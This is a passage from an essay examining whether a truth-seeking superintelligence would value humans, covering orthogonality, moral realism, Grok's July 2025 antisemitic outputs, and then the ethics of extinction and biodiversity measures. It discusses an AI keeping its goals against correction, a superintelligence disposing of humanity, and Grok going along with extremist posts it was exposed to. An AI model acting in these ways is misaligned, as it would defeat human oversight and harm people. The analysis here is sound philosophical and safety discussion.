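The realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better: ancestors who felt that their children mattered looked after them, and so had more descendants, whether or not children really matter. She compares such a judgement to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, which people explain by its usefulness rather than its truth.

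Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the hypothesis that our moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular moral claim is true and the other side if that claim is false, so the dilemma raises no new problem for them. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard course, discusses the common response that if Street's argument defeats realism about what we have reason to do, it should also defeat realism about what we have reason to believe, which is much harder to give up.

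Street's argument is a problem for Musk even if it doesn't refute realism. Her list of judgements that selection favours begins with the judgement that we have reason to do what promotes our own survival. Selection would lead us to think our survival important whether or not it was. So if there are moral truths and evolution didn't track them, we can't be confident that a superintelligence that discovered them would find that our survival matters.

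### Knowing and caring

A superintelligence should be able to find moral truths, even though they aren't physical objects. The forum post points out that mathematical truths aren't physical objects either, and a superintelligence would have to know a lot of mathematics. A mind that reasons well in general should also be able to reason about morality, and language models already discuss morality about as coherently as they discuss other things.

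The comparison with mathematics leaves out Street's point about where moral reasoning starts. People begin with thousands of moral judgements and compare them. A truth maximiser might begin with only the value that truth is worth having, and it isn't obvious how it could get from there to the wrongness of murder. It might also not know what pain is like, though according to the post it could work this out, or try to become conscious because people recommend it, just as we might try an unfamiliar feeling if many aliens told us it was good. It might do so, but only if it first thought moral questions were worth investigating, which again depends on its standard of importance.

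Bostrom disputes the third premise, which is about motivation. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks him irrational, and Bostrom is willing to grant this, but the man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense if he planned well for what he cares about, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

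The orthogonality thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom says it doesn't depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire for something else, or might be extremely intelligent but lack what it takes to understand moral truths fully. *The Domain of Orthogonality* replies that he concedes too little, because moral truths that motivate by themselves would rule out a large part of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals.

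Internalism is the view that moral judgement motivates by itself. In its strong form, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Dung considers an argument from Olle Häggström, who examined moral realism as a challenge to Bostrom's view in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). If realism and strong internalism are both true, and moral truths are knowable, a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and so would want to do it. In the 2020 survey, about 41 per cent of the specialists favoured some form of internalism. If their views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

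Dung's main objection is that internalism is a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgements. A strong internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but would say that he was only using moral words, not making moral judgements. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it hadn't meant what it said, which Dung remarks "is not comforting."

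An AI would also have a reason to keep its existing goal. As Dung explains elsewhere, somebody who wants his football team to win should not want to lose that wish, because he might then join the other side. Similarly, a truth maximiser that learned it ought to protect people would have learned one more truth, but it would have a reason not to make protecting people its goal, because it would expect to learn fewer truths if it spent its time on that.

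People do change their most basic goals after thinking about them, and the forum post predicts that a superintelligence will do the same. Dung suggests that our truly final goals are drives such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. That is doubtful, since people have starved themselves to death for political causes. His better reply is that an AI may get its goals from a different process than the one that gives it its abilities. Developers can train a program to maximise almost any score. Some game-playing programs have learned to go in circles collecting points, and getting better at this didn't lead them to play the game as intended. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* concludes that if people can build human-level AIs at all, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals.

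We don't yet know whether this holds for a superintelligence. Dung admits that only some rewards might produce the skills needed for a wide range of real tasks. He quotes Peter Railton, who thinks, partly because of psychologists' findings about psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If Railton is right, an AI might be unlikely to become superintelligent without becoming fairly moral.

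But if moral truths could change the goals of anyone clever enough to find them, Musk's AI wouldn't need to seek truth. A paperclip maximiser would also have to learn a great deal about the world, and the moral truths it found would change its goals too. At most, seeking truth might lead the AI to look into morality sooner. If moral truths can't change an AI's goals, a truth maximiser would discover them and keep the goals it had.

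Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not keep us alive. Most moral views condemn killing people who want to live, but some versions of utilitarianism would allow it if the AI could use our matter to create much happier beings. The forum post accepts that we should be killed if that would be objectively good. Dung agrees that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Musk says he is on the human team, so he would presumably resist anyway.

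### Physicists who served bad governments

Patel gave Musk a concrete example of the problem. Physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany discovered new physics, so they must have been good at seeking truth about it, but nobody would want such scientists to become more and more powerful. A future version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, might be like those physicists.

Musk replied that being stuck in a system doesn't mean believing in it. His example was Wernher von Braun, who he said was on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons, until somebody realised he was the Nazis' best rocket engineer. Patel pointed out that von Braun then helped the Nazis, and called the physicist Werner Heisenberg an enthusiastic Nazi. Both men were simplifying, since the Gestapo did arrest von Braun but he belonged to the Nazi party and the SS, while Heisenberg never joined the party.

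Musk's reply supports Patel even if Musk is right about them. Even if von Braun privately disliked the regime, he still built its rockets, and he understood rockets equally well whichever side he was on. The excuse of being stuck also wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that nobody could control. It would act on its own values, and the example gives no reason to think that knowing physics would make those values good.

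When Patel asked whether he meant seeking truth in physics, maths or science, Musk said "Everything." This gives him a better answer than the one about von Braun. Nazism relied on false beliefs about race, and some Nazi physicists rejected Einstein's relativity because he was Jewish. Someone who insisted on the truth about everything would have had to give up much of the ideology. Many cruel policies depend on false beliefs, and an AI without those beliefs would at least not be cruel because of them.

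A commenter on the forum post explains why seeking truth isn't enough to make a mind value people. A child who steals without realising that it hurts anyone may stop when she finds out, but a psychopath who learns the same fact may not care. Knowledge improves the behaviour of people who already want to avoid hurting others. A superintelligence could understand us correctly and still take our land, just as a builder can understand ants and still build over their nest.

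### Grok's record

xAI has been trying to build a truthful AI for several years, with mixed results. Its worst public failure came in July 2025. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The full instruction, which If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes, added that the claims had to be well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

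xAI apologised and blamed its software. In the statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said that it intended Grok to be helpful and truthful, and that the cause was an update to code outside the underlying language model, which had been active for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones.

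This may well be what happened. But the code only exposed Grok to the posts, and Grok went along with them. A mind that cared about truth could read a thousand posts praising Hitler without being persuaded. So xAI's explanation suggests that Grok's truthfulness depended heavily on the other text it was given.

Musk also thought Grok's training data was flawed. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes his complaint of 13 July that the internet contains a vast amount of left-wing falsehood and a smaller amount from the right, with little in between. Yudkowsky and Soares report that he hoped to fix this by training new versions on cleaner data. They doubt this would work, because rewarding an AI for true statements doesn't necessarily make it care about truth. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please". It sometimes answered as if it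 were Musk, and xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up what he, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects.

Adjusting Grok's politics was no easier. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes tests by The New York Times, which found that, by 11 July, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions in an ideology survey and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

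More recent evaluations differ on how truthful Grok has become. In one study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that almost 36 per cent of the chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok had the highest rate, at almost 52 per cent. Its biased answers mostly leaned right, while those of the other three leaned left.

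Grok did much better on a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Kuzevska, in a newsletter on the test version of Grok 4.20, quotes the company's finding that when Grok didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one only 22 per cent of the time. This was the lowest rate the company had found, with Claude Haiku 4.5 next at 25 per cent. At this rate, if Grok knew the answers to 60 questions out of 100, it would get about nine of the other 40 wrong and decline to answer the remaining 31. A model does well on this test by admitting ignorance, which is a kind of honesty, whereas Forum AI's error rate measures accuracy, so a chatbot could do well on one and badly on the other.

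Some of Grok's admirers seem to mean something else by truth-seeking. Fox News' *OpenAI faces lawsuit over ChatGPT triggering users delusional spiral* describes a question to which Grok answered yes and ChatGPT answered no, while Gemini and Claude answered that it was too nuanced for either. The podcast host Katie Miller praised Grok for its truth-seeking. But a short answer isn't more truthful than a long one if the question is complicated.

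Grok's record doesn't show how a truth maximiser would behave, because Grok isn't one. It is a language model that xAI has trained and instructed to say true things. Its failures are evidence that this is hard to do, which supports the doubt that anyone could reliably give an AI the goal Musk has in mind. They aren't evidence that an AI with that goal would admire Hitler, and Musk can fairly say that the MechaHitler posts were a failure to seek truth. But better results wouldn't help his case much either. If the next Grok answered every question about elections correctly, we would know that it could identify the winners, but we still wouldn't know whether it valued human life.

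## What is lost when a world has no humans or no life

Suppose a superintelligence knew everything about people but didn't value them, and got rid of them. Most of us feel that this would be a terrible loss, but it is hard to say what would be lost, since nobody would be left to miss anything. Philosophers were arguing about empty worlds long before anyone worried about AI, and one of their best-known arguments compares two worlds that never had any people in them.

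### Moore's two worlds

In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) imagines two worlds that no human has ever seen or ever could see. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. If we had to produce one of the two and could achieve nothing better, he thinks we would have a duty to produce the beautiful one.

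Moore was attacking Henry Sidgwick, his former teacher, who had written that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Sidgwick believed that only happiness is good for its own sake. He argued that, on calm reflection, we can justify the importance of a painting or a theorem only by what it does for the happiness of sentient beings. He added that common sense values such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they bring. For example, people complain of wasted effort when a branch of science seems unlikely ever to be useful. Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about unseen beauty, but Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, recalls that early reviewers found Moore's book less original than its rhetoric suggested, and that one of them saw Sidgwick's influence throughout.

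Moore's argument succeeds if the beautiful world is even slightly better, apart from anyone's feelings, because Sidgwick's principle would then be false. Moore admits that nobody will ever face such a choice, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane 2013) notes that elsewhere in the book Moore calls the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible". By 1912, when he published *Ethics*, he had come to think that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, so neither of his two worlds could have any value of its own.

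To find out whether a thing is good in itself, Moore imagines it existing entirely alone and asks whether its existence would be good. This method assumes that the thing keeps its value when everything around it disappears. That is true of intrinsic value in the strict sense, which a thing has because of its own internal features. Pain, for example, is just as bad in a tiny universe as in an infinite one. But some things seem worth having for their own sake partly because of how they relate to other things. Kahane gives the example of a broken ancient statue, which is more precious if few others like it exist. Alone in an empty universe, the statue would be a lump of marble that nobody had carved, so Moore's test would miss much of its value.

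Moore also warned that a whole may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Someone's enjoyment of the view of a valley may be very valuable even if an unseen valley is worth nothing. So a thing that fails the test may still be an essential part of something good.

The other difficulty is that we imagine both worlds from a human point of view. Moore fills the ugly world with everything "most disgusting to us", so his readers judge it by human tastes, and a dung beetle might prefer it. We can think about an unseen world without contradiction, just as a novelist can describe an empty room. But we may prefer the beautiful world because we enjoy imagining its mountains, not because the mountains themselves have value. If Moore had described both worlds as long lists of the positions of atoms, his readers would probably have cared much less which one existed. He could reply that they cared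 less only because they no longer understood what the lists described.

### The last man on Earth

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, who later called himself Richard Sylvan, published a thought experiment about the last man alive. Lamb, in *The Last Man*, a study of the example's logic, credits him with first presenting it to a contemporary audience. In it, a catastrophe has killed everyone except one man, and there will be no people after him. He spends the rest of his life destroying every other living thing he can. In the version retold in The Ethics Centre's *The last man on earth*, he does this painlessly and efficiently, down to the microbes.

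Most people feel that he does something wrong. Routley thought the dominant Western view of ethics couldn't explain this, because it took only human interests into account. He called that view human chauvinism. According to *The Early Development of Environmental Ethics* (2010), he regarded it as a form of class chauvinism, which is blind loyalty to one's own group and unjustifiable discrimination against outsiders.

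In a variant of the last man thought experiment, the survivors are a whole generation who know they can't have children. They exterminate the wild animals, cut down the forests and farm or quarry what is left, because they want food and work. Unlike the last man, who may simply be mad, they behave much as people already do.

The argument from these cases to value in nature has three premises:

1. The last man acts wrongly.
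2. He harms nobody.
3. An act that harms nobody can be wrong only if it destroys something that has value for its own sake.

If all three are true, some of what he destroys has final value, whatever use people might have had for it.

The second premise is false if the last man kills animals. A deer that dies painlessly still loses the rest of its life, which may well harm it. So the usual thought experiment may show only that humans are not the only creatures that matter, which Sidgwick could accept. To test whether life without consciousness has final value, we have to imagine a last man who shares the world only with plants, fungi and microbes, and destroys them all.

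Even then he might be destroying something useful, because conscious animals evolved on Earth from ancestors that probably felt nothing, and they might evolve again. To rule this out, suppose the Sun will boil the oceans a month after he dies. It is then much less obvious that he does anything wrong by burning down a forest that would have stood unseen for one more month.

Thomas Hill rejected the third premise in a 1983 essay. He described a man who bought a house, cut down an old avocado tree and covered the garden with asphalt. Hill suggested that we ask what sort of person would do that, rather than what rights or value the tree had. Someone who destroys plants without a thought may lack humility or be unable to appreciate anything that doesn't serve him. On this explanation, the last man's act shows bad character whether or not trees have value of their own. Similarly, we might think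 badly of a man who spat on a photograph of his dead mother, even though this wouldn't hurt the photograph.

Routley's defenders can ask why a good person should care about trees if trees aren't worth caring about. After all, we don't think a man lacks humility because he crushes gravel. Hill answers that humble and appreciative people usually come to care about nature for its own sake, so indifference to it is often a sign that a person lacks these qualities. That seems true of most people, but it makes the case against the last man somewhat indirect.

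We can test Hill's explanation by removing the man. Suppose that he dies peacefully and leaves the forests alone, and a week later a meteorite burns them all down. If the planet is worse afterwards, nobody's bad character can be the reason. Kahane comes close to this case when he remarks that few people would call it an improvement if an asteroid made a magnificent series of craters but destroyed all life on Earth. That is surely right, but the asteroid would kill the animals too. If only plants and microbes died, many people would probably feel less sure. (Environmental philosophers who think that species are valuable in themselves have other arguments as well.)

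### Alone in the universe

People who think that nothing has value without conscious beings often feel that even conscious beings can't matter much, because the universe is so large. The observable universe contains roughly 300 sextillion stars. Kahane argues that the size of the universe makes no difference to our importance, and that its emptiness may make us extremely important.

He first distinguishes value from significance. If you spill coffee on your suit and then witness a terrible accident, the stain is as bad as it was before, but it no longer deserves your attention. So a thing's significance depends on what else of value there is. Its cosmic significance is the attention it deserves when everything is considered. If dust and dead planets have no value, they don't reduce the attention we deserve, just as someone crying out in agony deserves as much concern alone in a vast hall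 as in a cupboard.

The argument, which Kahane calls "embarrassingly simple", is that we have value and, if we are alone, nothing else in the universe does. In that case, only we deserve attention, even from the point of view of the whole universe.

"We" can mean humans or all the sentient creatures on Earth. Almost everyone agrees that the suffering and death of innocent people and animals matters, and that is enough to support the claim about sentient creatures. Kahane thinks that even a snail's faint awareness would be precious in a universe with no other consciousness. To give humans a special place, he also has to claim that intelligence and what it makes possible bring a superior kind of value. Most philosophers accept something like this, whether they emphasise thought, love or morality. Those who reject it would still have to admit that humans are important because their actions affect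 the rest of life on Earth, though this is a less flattering reason.

The claim that nothing else has value is harder to defend. Kahane quotes the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that we would fail to find anything good in itself in a universe without minds. But suppose the early Moore was right and an unseen canyon has a tiny value of its own. Then so do the canyons of Mars and, presumably, those on countless planets elsewhere. If the unseen scenery around each star were worth only a hundred-billionth of a human life, all of it together would be worth

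$$3\times10^{23}\times10^{-11}=3\times10^{12}$$

lives, or several hundred times as many as there are people alive. A value that is negligible in one place may not be negligible in 300 sextillion places.

Kahane finds this absurd. If God had to choose between a barren universe full of elaborate chasms and a flat, boring one with sentient life, he thinks God should clearly create the one with sentient life. So either canyons have no value unless somebody contemplates them, or their value is lexically inferior to that of sentient beings, meaning that no number of canyons could outweigh one person.

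If the dictionary rule covers everything that happens to sentient beings, it would be right to destroy every canyon that nobody would ever see to prevent one mild headache. A milder solution is that each additional canyon adds less value than the one before. If each were worth half as much as the last, an infinite number of them would be worth only twice as much as the first. But then a canyon's value would depend on how many others there were, so it wouldn't be intrinsic in Moore's sense. Kahane could accept this, because he thinks rarity can add to the value of humans too.

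Kahane's argument also requires that there be little or no life elsewhere. Kant was ready to bet everything he had that some other planet has inhabitants, but nobody has found any evidence of them. Kahane assumes that if there are others, there are probably very many, which would massively dilute our significance. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anybody Out There* (2016) describes our disappearance from such a universe as "no more than a sad footnote".

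Kahane's argument is about how much attention humanity deserves compared with everything else, but most of what is bad about our extinction would be just as bad if the galaxy were full of life. A woman who loses her son loses no less because there are mothers on other planets. Her grief is equally bad in itself however much grief there is elsewhere, and only its share of the total changes.

Kahane argues in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that importance doesn't require large-scale effects on the universe, though other people think we are unimportant because we can't have them. A supernova changes a great deal of matter, but it has no significance if it makes no difference to anything valuable. He concedes in the earlier paper that humans in particular aren't especially needed, since other creatures as good as us or better might have evolved in our place. But none have, as far as we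 know, and if life is rare we would be very hard to replace.

### Why extinction would be bad

Everyone alive today will die, whether or not humanity survives. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even if humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and too soon. But other people will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

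Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) explains that he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, although he expected most people to disagree. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. But survivors of the first war could rebuild, and Nick Bostrom has given $10^{16}$ as a conservative estimate of how many people could live in the future. If those lives would be good and their absence counts as a loss, the difference between the two wars is more than a million times as large as the difference between peace and the first war. If their absence doesn't count, it is about a hundredth as large.

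Many people think that it doesn't count. They feel that we ought to make people happy but have no similar reason to make happy people, so that creating another person is neutral. This is harder to maintain than it sounds. Imagine three possible worlds, with numbers for how well people's lives go:

| World | Bob | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 6 |

B adds Ann to A, so if creating people is neutral, B isn't worse than A. C is better than B, since the same two people exist and Ann gains more than Bob loses. If C were worse than A, B would be too, which we have just denied. So C can't be worse than A, even though it differs from A only in that Bob is worse off and Ann, whose existence was supposed to be neutral, has been added. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it swallows up the harm to Bob.

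Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses this objection and offers a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't require maximising the number of happy lives. He argues that humanity itself has final value, and that the proper response is to sustain it, just as somebody who loves the cathedral at Chartres wants it to remain standing but needn't want a thousand more cathedrals. On this view a small population that lasted could be enough, whereas on Parfit's view it would be a great waste if there could have been more people with good lives.

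It is less clear what we would be sustaining. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that few people think humanity is just all the living humans, and that people seem to mean something like a corporate entity, independent of its parts. Many definitions also include some of the reasons for valuing humanity. If humanity means a species with art, science and morality, people who lost all three would no longer be humanity, even if they lived on for a million years. And if art, science and morality are what we value, we might have nearly as much reason to sustain another species that had them.

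Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, lists four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause them psychological trauma. She judges these reasons by contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. She accepts only the harms to people who exist, because people who never exist can't reject anything and the loss of civilisation isn't in itself a complaint that any individual could make. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), replying to this line of argument in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, trace part of it to the claim that nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence.

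Suppose everyone alive happily agrees to have no children, lives in comfort and dies of old age. If nobody suffers from the decision, a contractualist has no objection. Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons for keeping the species going come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, who would want someone to carry on what they had started. That would explain why such an agreement is unlikely, but it wouldn't show that it was wrong. Contractualism is also a theory about wrongful acts, so if an asteroid killed everyone, Finneron-Burns could still say that the world was worse even though nobody had acted wrongly.

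Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions like hers equivalence views, because they equate the badness of extinction with the badness of how it happens. Parfit and Frick hold further-loss views, on which extinction is bad for an additional reason. Torres also describes pro-extinctionist views, on which it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

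### Would an empty world be better?

The philosopher David Benatar gives the best-known argument for preferring an empty world in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He relies on a difference between pain and pleasure:

| | If a person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good that it is absent |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad that it is absent |

Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Someone who never exists avoids every pain and is deprived of nothing, so on this view coming into existence is always a harm. It follows that a world with no sentient beings is no worse than ours, and Benatar thinks it is better. He thinks we should stop having children and let humanity die out, but not kill anyone, because death harms those who already exist.

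In support, he says that we are sad for people who suffer in a distant country, but we aren't sad for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. He also says that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones.

Both observations have other explanations. We don't pity the missing islanders because there is nobody to pity, but we could still think the world would be better if happy people lived on the island. And a duty to have children would demand an enormous amount from parents, which is a good reason to deny it even if happy children make the world better.

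Benatar's table also seems inconsistent about people who never exist. They aren't deprived of pleasure, but they aren't relieved to avoid pain either. If the absence of pain can be good without being good for anyone, Benatar has to explain why the absence of pleasure can't be worse than pleasure without being worse for anyone. His view also implies that a life of eighty blissful years and one pinprick would have been better if it had never begun, because never existing avoids the pinprick and loses nothing. Benatar accepts this, but most people would think it a reason to reject the asymmetry.

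Someone can reject Benatar's argument and still prefer an empty world to some inhabited ones. *On the prospects of longtermism* allows that if the world were hellish, painlessly ending all sentient life might do a great deal of good. AM's world, with its five tortured captives, is a clear example. Handfield goes further and argues that impartial reasons to prolong the species will probably become reasons to hasten its end. Both claims depend on how much suffering there is or will be, so better lives would answer them, but would answer Benatar only if nobody ever suffered.

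Imagine again that everyone happily agrees to have no children. The four accounts judge this ending very differently:

| Account | What is bad about extinction | The happy, childless ending |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Good lives that never begin | Extremely bad, if the future would have been good |
| Frick | The loss of humanity itself | Bad |
| Finneron-Burns | Suffering, early death and trauma | Not wrong |
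| Benatar | Harm to those who die or live through it | Better than carrying on |

### What people think when asked

Parfit predicted that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) was the first study to test this. The researchers asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. They then asked those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last whether the first and second outcomes differed more than the second and third. They counted people who saw the greater difference between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction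 "uniquely bad".

Different people got different versions of the question. One was about zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, and a fourth added that this future would be long and wonderful, without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column is for people who regarded preventing such catastrophes as the most important cause.

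| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to preventing extinction (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

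Parfit correctly predicted how people would answer the plain question. Schubert and colleagues think that people feel so strongly for the victims that they neglect what comes afterwards. People give more weight to the future of the species when the catastrophe sterilises its victims instead of killing them, or when the victims are zebras. In the American sample, though, the effect of the sterilisation version was not statistically significant.

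The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, about a sixth of the British participants who answered the plain question and a third of the Oxford students. If they are included, only 24 of the 99 students found extinction uniquely bad, a share much closer to the general public's.

The survey is weak evidence about whether Parfit was right that extinction is so much worse. If a short reminder can double the share who agree with him, people may not have had a settled opinion beforehand. The reminder might have made them think more carefully, or it might have led them to guess the answer the researchers wanted. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit, which slightly favours the first explanation. The wonderful future also changes the case by guaranteeing that the lost lives would have been good. Most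 people's judgement seems to depend heavily on that, as Parfit's own argument does.

In a separate American sample of 183 people, 78 per cent called extinction bad. They were also asked whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence, and their answers averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, very close to the neutral midpoint. Those who thought it does were more likely to think extinction bad, but the link was fairly weak.

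Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans again, and people in China for the first time, whether human extinction would be bad, but didn't repeat Parfit's comparison. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69 and 66 per cent said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, as did 70 per cent of 143 people in China. These figures are lower than the earlier 78 per cent, perhaps because people could now answer "neither good nor bad", and roughly a fifth to a quarter did. About 7 per cent of the Americans and 9 per cent of the Chinese thought extinction would be good, so the "extinctionists" Musk complains about exist but are a small minority.

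The Americans considered preventing extinction less important than improving law and order, but more important than improving transport. Of the reasons extinction would be bad, they gave most weight to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The first two are further losses in Torres's sense, and the third is the kind of harm that Finneron-Burns accepts. Most of them imagined a catastrophe with great suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one would be bad.

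## Whether a variety of species is valuable without consciousness

The last man's victims usually include animals, so his story can't show whether living things matter when none of them is conscious. Comparing two planets is a cleaner test. On one, a single species of alga fills every ocean. The other has the same weight of living matter, spread across a million species of plants, fungi and microbes. Nobody will ever visit either planet, and nothing on them will ever evolve consciousness. If the second planet is better, variety is good even where nobody experiences it. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, mentions such comparisons as a possible argument for the value of variety, though few philosophers have used them.

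Most defenders of biodiversity have Earth in mind, and they make three claims about it that are easily confused. The first is that variety is good, so many kinds of living thing are better than few. The second is that each species is good, so every extinction is a loss whatever replaces it. The third is that the natural history that produced the species is good. *Valuing Species*, a set of lecture slides from Manchester University, gives an estimate by the biologist E. O. Wilson that biodiversity took 20 million years to recover from the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Someone who valued only variety could regard that as a long but temporary loss, because other species eventually filled the gap, while someone who valued each species would think the loss permanent. Someone who valued natural history might not consider the extinction a loss at all, since it was part of that history.

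### How to count living things

The simplest measure of variety is *species richness*, the number of species in a place. According to Wilson's counts, repeated by Manchester University, biologists in 1987 knew of 290,000 species of beetle and 42,580 of vertebrates. If only the number of species mattered, losing every fish, amphibian, reptile, bird and mammal would be about a seventh as bad as losing every beetle.

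*Evenness* is how equally the species share the individuals. Suppose four species of insect each make up 25 per cent of the insects in one meadow, while in the next meadow the same four make up 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent. Both meadows have a richness of 4, but someone walking through the second would see one species almost everywhere. Shannon's entropy $H$ can measure how hard it is to guess which species the next insect will belong to, if each species' share of the individuals, $p_i$ for species $i$, takes the place of a message's probability. Ecologists then calculate

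$$D=2^{H}.$$

$D$ is the *effective number of species*, the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy. In the first meadow $H$ is 2 bits, so $D$ is 4. In the second $H$ is only 0.24 bits, and $D$ is about 1.2. (Biologists usually take natural logarithms and calculate $e^H$, which gives the same answer.)

The last step matters because entropy falls much more slowly than variety in the ordinary sense. If a disease wiped out half of a million equally common species, the entropy would fall by only 5 per cent, from 19.9 bits to 18.9, while the effective number would fall by half. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, insists that entropies "are not themselves diversities" and that ecologists should convert them to effective numbers.

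An effective number can still hide a loss. The three rare insects in the second meadow add only 0.2 to $D$ between them, so a conservationist who relied on it would hardly notice if all three died out, although they may well be the ones in danger. Ecologists can adjust this with a number $q$:

$$D_q=\Bigl(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At $q=0$ rare species count as much as common ones, and the second meadow scores 4. As $q$ approaches 1 the formula gives the earlier score of 1.2, and at $q=2$ it gives 1.06. Jost has practical reasons for preferring some values of $q$, but we can't learn from biology how much a rare insect ought to matter.

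None of this takes account of how different the species are. Four closely related beetles have an effective number of 4 if they are equally common, and so do a beetle, a fern, a fungus and a whale. *Phylogenetic diversity*, which the biologist Daniel Faith proposed in 1992, is the total length of the branches on the family tree that connects the species. Suppose the four beetles separated from one another 10 million years ago. Their branches add up to 40 million years. For the mixed group, biologists' dates are rough, but in round numbers the fern's ancestors parted from those of the other three 1.5 billion years ago, the fungus's parted from the animals' 1.1 billion years ago, and the beetle's and the whale's parted 0.6 billion years ago. The four separate branches and the two stretches of shared ancestry come to

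$$1.5+1.1+0.6+0.6+0.4+0.5=4.7\text{ billion years}.$$

| Community | Richness | Effective species | Phylogenetic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four beetles, 25% each | 4 | 4 | 0.04 billion years |
| Four beetles, 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% | 4 | 1.2 | 0.04 billion years |
| Beetle, fern, fungus and whale, 25% each | 4 | 4 | 4.7 billion years |

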